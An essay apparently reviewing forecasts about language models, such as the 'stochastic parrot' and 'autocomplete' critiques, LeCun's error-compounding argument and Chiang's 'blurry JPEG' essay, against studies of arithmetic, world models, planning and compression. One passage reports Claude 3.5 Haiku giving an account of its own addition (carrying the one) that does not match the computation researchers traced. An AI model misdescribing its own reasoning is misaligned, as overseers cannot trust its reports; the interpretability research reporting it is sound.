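| Three-digit subtraction | under 10 | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | under 10 | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | under 10 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

The forecast was wrong. GPT-3 solved most two-digit additions without any solved examples in its prompt. The forecast therefore fails even if, as Bender and Koller might have replied, solved examples tell a model something that ordinary text does not. They had already allowed that explicit cues in a prompt can do this. GPT-3 did poorly on longer numbers, so it had not mastered addition in general, but the forecast concerned a single-digit sum.

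Their experiment was weak evidence for such a broad claim. As Michael noted, GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, which does not always give the correct answer. In a novel, "Three plus five equals" may well introduce a child's mistake. A wrong continuation therefore did not show that the model could not add.

The result also bears on the claim about how the models work. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had therefore not copied most of its answers from the same problem in its training text. One can call an answer such as 225 a recombination of observed forms because the model had seen the digits 2 and 5, but every number anyone writes is a recombination in that sense. If "sequences" means anything longer than single digits, the description does not explain how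 GPT-3 got the answers right.

The forecast followed from the conceptual claim that pure language models cannot learn meaning and the further assumption that arithmetic requires interpreting language in terms of an external world, which Bender and Koller called the world of arithmetic. Defenders can keep the conceptual claim by dropping that assumption and saying that arithmetic turned out to need only form. The claim then predicts nothing about arithmetic, and it predicts less each time someone makes the same move for another task. By March 2021 Bender and colleagues were asking what researchers would learn if a large model could "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". Anyone who calls a pass cheating has already assumed that it is not evidence of understanding.

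### Looking for a model of the world

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denied that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world", but the reason it gave was about listeners and intentions. That reason does not imply that a network trained on text will fail to represent the things the text describes. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it represents them.

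Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It received only sequences of labels such as E3 and D3, without the rules or a picture of the board. The next move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They also trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02 per cent, so memorising whole games cannot explain the result.

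They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so they also altered the activity to match a different board. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have led to that board. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe works if it labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

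Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the idea that learning to predict sequences cannot produce a model of what the sequences are about. But it is an easy case, because the moves determine the board completely, the board has only 64 squares, and the training data covered the game thoroughly. English text describes a much larger world and leaves most of it out.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a model can predict well from a faulty representation of the world. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York, and the directions the models produced were nearly always valid. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets. Closing one per cent of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent, because it could not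 reliably produce routes around the closures.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces acting on the planets, to see whether it had organised its predictions around Newton's law of gravity. The predicted forces fitted a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of solar systems. Their Othello models similarly tended to confuse different boards with the same legal next moves.

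Studies of arithmetic in language models also found collections of shortcuts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) traced correct answers to many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) followed Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as school textbooks do. The parrot metaphor fits the model's explanation quite well, but not its calculation.

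These shortcuts give correct answers to sums the model has not seen, so they are more than stored phrases. But they fall short of a grasp of the underlying rule and can fail when conditions change. Bender and colleagues were wrong to rule out any model of the world because of how systems are trained. Researchers have to establish how complete and reliable such world models are for each network and each subject.

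### Forecasts about people

The social claims in the 2021 paper have held up much better. Bender later said she and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the argument. In late 2020 most language models were still components of larger systems, for instance choosing the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about what would happen once people began publishing text that the models had written.

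Bender and colleagues expected models to reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training data, both subtly and through open abuse. Open abuse was already well documented by then, so the subtle cases are the better test. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and more often recommended convicting them of crimes. Training on human ratings had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this hidden prejudice.

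"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also predicted that models would train on text written by earlier models. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 online articles from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training text. Graphite estimated that AI had written about half of the recent ones, although the AI detector it used makes mistakes. Wikipedia, another of GPT-3's sources, banned AI-generated text from its articles in March 2026, according to a headline from the news site Decrypt that Bender lists among press coverage in *Media*.

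The paper mentioned services that would write term papers automatically. In a 2025 survey of about a thousand British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 per cent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and 18 per cent had put AI-written text directly into that work. The paper also warned that extremists could fill recruitment boards with generated messages. That forecast is harder to score because the paper described a possible use without saying how common it would become.

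The prediction about retraining has held up less well. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in public language. Leading developers now release models trained on more recent text at least once a year, though nobody has shown that this is often enough.

These successes are weak evidence about whether models lack meaning. OpenAI was much more optimistic about language models, yet when it announced GPT-2 in 2019 it also warned that people could use them to produce fake news, impersonation and spam. Bias in the training text would also affect a model that understood what it read, and a more capable model would write better term papers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" got these predictions right because its authors knew how people read and what the web contains.

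### What Bender says the phrase was for

In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said the metaphor was meant to vividly convey that language models handle only the form of language. She now thinks it is better to base the metaphor on the verb "to parrot" than on the bird, since real parrots no doubt have inner lives. She answered the objection that models produce new sentences by pointing to the word "stochastic", which means that the model parrots its training data, but not word for word.

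People also came to use the phrase in other ways. In 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By 2025 it stood for one side of a public dispute, and Bender debated OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on whether chatbots really understand at the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. Bender said in the 2024 interview that people invested in AI had taken the phrase as an insult to the technology and then applied it to other people. She considers it a description of a language model, but dehumanising when used of a person.

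In a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Bender said that the phrase was never a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate text, according to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. The argument over its meaning has continued. In October, Salvaggio (2026) called the analogy "increasingly contested" in a close reading of the original paper, and noted that both Bender and Mitchell had published updates that year.

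Bender went further than the definition in a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. Random guessing among three-digit numbers would get about one subtraction in a thousand right, and GPT-3 got 94 per cent of three-digit subtractions right. She may have meant that nothing in the training favours true statements over likely ones. That is a fair description of a base model, which will repeat a common error as readily as a fact.

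Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that language models repeatedly output likely next words, based on how word forms are distributed in text, and that the people testing them mistake the result for reasoning. She also argues that claims about a model's abilities are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces better answers than chance. The studies of Othello-GPT and of addition supply parts of such a theory for narrow tasks.

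Her description fits base models better than today's assistants. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They said it did not apply to systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data also specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. People's ratings and automatic checks of answers also give a model information that is not in the text alone. After reinforcement learning, the token a model rates most likely is not necessarily the one that would most often come next in human writing. Anyone who calls such an assistant a stochastic parrot therefore needs a further argument that covers this later training.

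## Fancy autocomplete

Calling a language model autocomplete is a weaker claim than calling it a parrot, because it describes only the training task. Well-known researchers have still made opposite predictions based on it.

### Marcus, Sutskever and Hinton

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected next-token prediction to produce shallow, unreliable systems. In a passage quoted in Grunewald's blog post *Against LLM Reductionism* (8 March 2023), Marcus argued that larger systems were no more reliable or truthful because they had no models of the world: "They're just trying to autocomplete our sentences." In another passage he granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but attributed this to more data about how people use sequences of words, which helps a pattern matcher without giving it comprehension.

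OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after Grunewald's post. The next day Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, recorded a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). Sutskever argues in the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal. Any suspect's name would be grammatical, so a reader has to put the clues together to predict the right one.

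The detective novel example shows what very accurate prediction would require. But training rewards any improvement in prediction, and a network could get better at naming the culprit without any grasp of the plot, by learning that the culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest. Marcus and Sutskever disagreed about whether training moves a network from such shortcuts to following the clues, which is an empirical question.

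Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had taught Sutskever, made the same argument on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in October 2023. He agreed that the models are just trying to predict the next word, but said doing so very accurately requires understanding the sentences. GPT-4 had been released seven months earlier, so he was explaining abilities people had already seen.

Sutskever's remarks also came after GPT-4, but OpenAI had acted on the idea for years. He recalled believing when the company started that a network that compressed data very well would have to discover what produced the data. OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network was trained without labels for this. The result encouraged the company to train the first GPT.

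At Stanford in April 2023, Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding", according to Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). If this is a definition, then anything that predicts well understands, and the claim is impossible to refute. Marcus's "genuine comprehension" is just as hard to test.

Their disagreement about reliability is easier to check. Sutskever told Huang that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making the networks truly useful, and he expected much of the next two years' progress to be in reliability. Marcus saw the same weakness but thought larger models would not fix it. Models have since become much more reliable, and they now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Sutskever's forecast was the better one. Training on prediction alone may not explain all of the improvement, since developers had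 by then added a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Sutskever had said that the second stage of training would make models more reliable. Models also still make mistakes, so Marcus's forecast has not failed if he meant only that larger models would never be free of them, but that is a much weaker forecast.

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote around the same time that being programmed to predict the next word was "not the dunk some people think it is". He pointed out that animals are just programmed to survive and reproduce. Grunewald made a similar point with an imaginary breeding programme in which only the chimpanzees best at predicting words on the internet have offspring. After a trillion years, their descendants might know a lot about mathematics and people, because both help with prediction. The comparison does not show what such a process would produce. Grunewald thought the word "just"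 led readers to conclude too much, such as that models only memorise or cannot make plans.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, derived a limit from the fact that models write one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture on 28 March, let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

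P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and the answer has 500 tokens, or roughly a page, the probability that it is correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7 per cent. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but not that it could remove the problem. In the slides, he called such models "doomed" and the fault "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how much a lower error rate would help. The chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the error rate is 1 per cent per token, and about every 700 when it is 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, a model would need an error rate of about seven in a million to have an even chance of getting 100,000 tokens right.

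The algebra is correct, but it assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption. Slides for a seminar at New York University include the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

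The error rate is clearly not constant. After "Neil", "Armstrong" is easy, whereas the first digit of a long product is hard. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes dividing an answer into k key tokens, which hold its argument together, and n − k others, with a separate error rate for each kind:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the average error rate stays at 1 per cent, concentrating the errors in a few key tokens makes a fully correct answer slightly less likely. Concentrating them does help if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose that a 500-token answer has 25 key tokens, each with an error rate of 2 per cent, and that each of the other tokens has an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The answer is correct about 60 per cent of the time. If an answer ten times as long has only 50 key tokens, it is correct about 35 per cent of the time. A constant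 error rate that gave 60 per cent for the short answer would give 0.6 per cent for the long one. These figures are invented, and one would need to measure how quickly key tokens accumulate in real answers.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. A model might make no errors on half of its problems and have an error rate of 2 per cent per token on the other half. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent, but about half of its 500-token answers would be correct, compared with 0.7 per cent under LeCun's formula.

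*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on long, repetitive tasks with only one correct output, such as addition and replacing letters by a rule. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. It also varied more between batches than it would if each answer succeeded or failed independently. The variance was at most 1.9 times the expected amount for simple addition and letter replacement, but about five times for a task from quantum mechanics. LeCun was therefore right that long outputs can cause trouble, even for strong models. But his formula predicts the wrong pattern of decline, because a constant error rate would lower accuracy steadily from the first token.

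The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic for models that reason in writing. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that a model working in steps can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If the text goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at

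r / (e + r)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.2, that is about 95 per cent, whether the text has 500 tokens or 50,000. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits a system that can check its own work, such as one with a program that verifies proofs, but reports no results.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (July 2026) defends the compounding argument. It assumes that adding tokens to two different texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a printed biography, where a false date in the first paragraph stays false. It does not fit a model that drafts a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line, because only the final version has to work.

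LeCun's forecast that the problem was unfixable without a major redesign failed within six months of the Harvard lecture. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The model still produced that text one token at a time. The Harvard slides had recommended abandoning reinforcement learning except to correct a system when its plans went wrong.

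LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to work on a different kind of AI at a new company. According to The Decoder, he argued in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown that token prediction cannot capture the continuous physical world. That claim is about what a model can learn rather than how its errors add up, so success with long texts and programs neither supports nor refutes it.

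### Planning ahead

Phone autocomplete suggests a word without planning how the sentence will end. People who called language models autocomplete often assumed that the models didn't plan either, and LeCun wrote in his Harvard slides that they "can't plan their answer".

That worry is separate from compounding error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model might fail to plan because of how it learned, even if it made no slips while writing. The study tested this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives the connections in scrambled order, along with a start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. During training it always sees the correct path so far, so after the first step it can look up which point comes next. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the models did not learn it, so they chose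 among the paths at random. They succeeded when they wrote the path backwards from the goal, which removes the need to look ahead.

A model trained on ordinary text can learn to plan. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had expected it to write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme, but it chose the rhyme first and then wrote a line that led to it.

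They used a method that breaks the network's internal activity into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. To check that Claude was using these features to plan, the researchers altered them, much as Li and colleagues had altered the activity of Othello-GPT. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", but no longer rhymed. They repeated this kind of intervention on 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in about 70 per cent of cases.

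The words before the last one are the best evidence of a plan, because Claude wrote a new line to suit the new ending. If the inserted feature had only changed the last word, Claude would have written "His hunger was like a starving green".

Next-token training can produce this behaviour because an error in predicting one word also changes how the network processes the earlier text it used for that prediction. Poets often choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it, so a network that computes likely rhymes at the line break will predict the following words better, and training reinforces that computation. But Claude had also been post-trained, and the study did not separate the effects of the two stages.

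The experiment refutes LeCun's written claim from a year earlier that such models cannot plan their answers at all. It gives little evidence of how far ahead they can plan, because a line of verse has fewer than ten words. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or Claude sometimes improvises. The experiment also didn't test planning in LeCun's usual, more demanding sense, which is using a model of the world to compare the results of different actions.

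### Embers of autoregression

The most successful forecasts based on the training task came from researchers who made no claim about what models could never do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked how training a model to predict each token from those before it (autoregression) would still affect its behavior when people used it for something else. They compared these effects to human back pain, which biologists have linked to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

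Their main derivation uses Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a task with only one correct answer, the second factor should not matter, because every wrong answer has a fit of zero. But a network learns the fit from examples and rarely gets it exactly right, so it leaves a little probability on several wrong answers and favours the common ones among them.

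A shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, shows how this works. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 as the code for "owl" and 0.05 as the code for "own". The sentence to decode begins "Are they now building a bridge of their", after which "own" might have a probability of 0.5 and "owl" of 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.025 for "own", so "own" scores far higher even though "owl" is correct. The probabilities are invented, but the sentence comes from the experiment, and GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that training pushes a model towards behaving as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

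"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was probable text. It also predicted that they would do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on equally simple rare ones, because they would have seen more examples. Finally, it predicted that the probability of the input would matter, but less than that of the output.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 decodes text more accurately when the correct answer is a likely sentence. The paper took 100 sentences from a news site, made less likely versions by replacing some words, and made still less likely ones by shuffling the word order. All of them were encoded in rot-13. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones, although the procedure is identical for both. When a single word in a sentence was changed to an unlikely one,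 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

How common a task is had an even larger effect. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of one, which people use to explain ciphers, and 76 per cent with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used. It decoded 2 per cent with a shift of two, and below 3 per cent with every shift other than one, three and thirteen. These percentages of correct answers from GPT-4 show the same pattern in other tasks.

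| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | first letters: 76 | second letters: 3 |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33 | 7/5 x + 31: 0 |
| Sort words | alphabetical: 80 | reverse alphabetical: 32 |

Sorting also helped test whether frequency was the cause or reversing an order is harder in itself. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mention ascending and descending order about equally often. If frequency was the cause, GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally well in both directions, and it did, scoring 82 and 80 per cent.

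GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, which fits the metaphor less well because rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggested that GPT-4's training data might differ from their sample, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The third prediction also received less support, since in the cipher test the probability of the input affected GPT-4's performance but had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's.

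The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy, so the effects were not limited to OpenAI's models.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test, because its developers had optimised it for reasoning as well as prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on the preview version. On the rot-13 task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had on ordinary ones, but the gap between probable and improbable sentences remained.

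The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared in the first tests of o1. For example, o1 formed words from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent. Scores that high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. o1 then did better at sorting words in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i", and it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the sentences were less probable.

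They also counted the hidden tokens that o1 generated before it answered. On all four tasks where they varied the probability of the correct answer, o1 used more tokens when that answer was improbable text. It also used far more tokens to form words from second letters than from first letters, though its scores were nearly equal, so the old bias partly showed up as extra tokens instead of lower scores.

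McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach, because o1's training rewarded reasoning and probably also prediction. That is fair, but their approach did not predict how large each effect would be. If the gap had vanished, they could have credited the reasoning training. Their forecast that some sensitivity to probability would remain could have failed, but it was correct.

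Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on the leading models of 2026. The nearest recent work is *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026), which shares an author with the original. They gave small open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Each model clearly favoured some shifts, even though random strings contain no evidence for any. This confirms that small recent models have built-in preferences about ciphers, but it does not show whether those preferences still cause errors when a strong model decodes real sentences.

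### Why the research forecast better than the slogan

Both "just autocomplete" and *Embers of Autoregression* start from the training task. The slogan's conclusion that ability is limited depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that good prediction needs only surface statistics. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues specified the task, the kind of text and the neural network's imperfect learning as their assumptions, and derived each prediction from a named combination of these. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as analysis at the computational level, a term from the study of vision for working out what problem a system has to solve before asking how it does so.

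They also limited their predictions to the form "X is harder than Y" and explicitly did not argue that models cannot do X. A claim that a shift of two is harder for models to decode than a shift of three can stay true as models improve, whereas a claim that models can't decode a shift of two would have failed as soon as one model did. The comparison would still have been wrong if GPT-4 had scored the same on both shifts, which is what someone who thought it had learned the general rule for shifting letters would have expected.

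The same caution limits what the approach can forecast. It predicted which of two tasks would be harder for GPT-4, but it did not indicate that o1, a year later, would form words from second letters almost perfectly. The paper also lists eight other supposed effects of training, including difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning and an inability to revise text already written. Many of these were based on failures that other researchers had already reported, so they count much less as forecasts than the predictions about probability do.

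## The blurry JPEG of the web

Chiang's essay of February 2023 starts from the premise that a language model has far too little space to store the whole web.

### What Chiang claimed

In compression, an encoder turns a file into a shorter one, and a decoder later expands it. In lossless compression, the decoder restores the original exactly. For example, a program might store "aaaaaaaabbbb" as "8a4b". In lossy compression, the decoder restores only an approximation. A program that rounds both 14.13 and 14.42 to 14 saves space, but no decoder can recover the original numbers. People use lossless compression for text and software, where one wrong character can be disastrous, and often use lossy compression for photographs, sound and video.

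Chiang argued that ChatGPT's invented facts are compression artefacts, like the wrong room sizes on the Xerox copy, and that people can catch them only by checking the original. If a system has discarded 99 per cent of its source, he wrote, people should expect it to make up much of what it produces. Image programs often estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, which is called interpolation. In his view, ChatGPT does this with text when someone asks it to describe losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

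ChatGPT's users already knew that it invented facts, so this part of the essay is an explanation and not a forecast. But Chiang also made claims that evidence could contradict:

1. The model does not store exact wording, so someone looking for a quotation will "never get an exact match".
2. Statistical analysis of text yields only a superficial approximation of a subject such as arithmetic, without its principles.
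3. Text written by models will degrade the web and later models, as repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades the image.
4. A company's willingness to train a new model on an older model's output is a measure of how good that output is.

He also wrote that the analogy "will no longer be applicable" once models produce output as good as their input.

### Predicting text compresses it

The metaphor is partly literal, because any model that predicts text can also compress it. In the invented example from earlier, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.25 and "a" 0.15 after "The answer is". A method called arithmetic coding divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in those proportions. "Yes" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.30, "no" the stretch from 0.30 to 0.55, and "a" the stretch from 0.55 to 0.70. If the text continues with "a", the encoder keeps that stretch and divides it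 among the tokens that could come next. If "question" then has a probability of 0.2, its stretch is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 long. At the end of the text, the encoder writes a binary number that lies inside the final stretch. A decoder with the same model can recover every token by repeating the divisions and finding which stretch contains the number each time.

Each binary digit, or bit, halves the part of the line where the number can be, so it takes about −log₂ p bits to pick out a stretch of length p. A text of tokens x₁ to xₙ therefore needs about

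− Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) bits

The words "a question" take about 5 bits in the example. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this sum is the penalty L that developers minimise in training. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that how well the method works depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

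In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. One of their models was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. They compared it with the general-purpose programs gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

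| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla did best on all three, even though photographs and sound were almost certainly new to it. The paper's abstract gives even better figures for those two, 43.4 and 16.4. The last column takes into account Chinchilla's parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes and are needed to decode the file. The method therefore saves space overall only for someone with terabytes of data to compress.

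These results complicate Chiang's contrast between lossy and lossless, because a system that can restore its source exactly need not answer by quoting it. Chiang argued that a lossless ChatGPT would answer every question by quoting a web page, and that people credit the real one with understanding only because it paraphrases. He was right that a model's parameters alone are at best a lossy copy of its training text. But the same parameters give a lossless copy when combined with a short code for each text that records what the model's predictions missed. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla as a lossless compressor without changing how it writes.

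### Better compression, better scores

Chiang discussed the prize that Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote "Language Modeling Is Compression", has offered since 2006 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. Hutter believes that the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang agreed that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Similarly, a program that can apply the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many words when it compresses pages about physics.

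Chiang thought language models had not learned the principles of arithmetic, because GPT-3 did badly at sums with long numbers and seemed not to carry the one. That evidence was nearly three years old when he wrote, and it came from one model. It was also a poor guide to what compression would eventually produce. Long sums are rare on the web, so a model can greatly improve its compression of the web before it learns to do them. Later models solved far harder mathematical problems, so the errors did not reveal a lasting limit. Chiang had better reason to doubt that correct sums show a grasp of the textbook rule, since researchers later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining shortcuts.

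A broader test came a year after his essay. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, then compared the results with scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each subject area.

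The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test's subject, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of general web pages with mathematics scores. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because the models appeared to have trained on some of the test questions. They studied only base models, since models tuned as assistants no longer predict arbitrary text. The correlation does not prove that better compression causes better reasoning, because larger models with more training data tend to improve at both.

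The result still favours Hutter's expectation over Chiang's. Chiang was right that training a language model compresses text, but his conclusion that the model would end up with only a superficial approximation does not follow. If he was also right that knowing a subject's principles saves space, pressure to compress is a reason to expect a model to learn them.

### How much fits into the parameters

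*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a model can store by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits of information. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

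At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta's largest Llama 3 model at launch had that many parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The parameters could hold about 0.05 per cent of that text, far less than the one per cent in Chiang's thought experiment. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes, which would fit compressed text better than plain text, but even at that size the share is under half a per cent.

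The rate of 3.6 bits is uncertain. The models in this experiment had at most about 20 million parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels. At the lower rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would store about 7 gigabytes. Either rate supports Chiang's premise that most of the text's detail must be lost.

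Chiang's metaphor fits less well once a model runs out of space. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text from the web. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and began to predict unfamiliar text better. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. The metaphor would not lead a reader to expect this improvement, because saving a photograph as a smaller JPEG does not make the program better at compressing other photographs.

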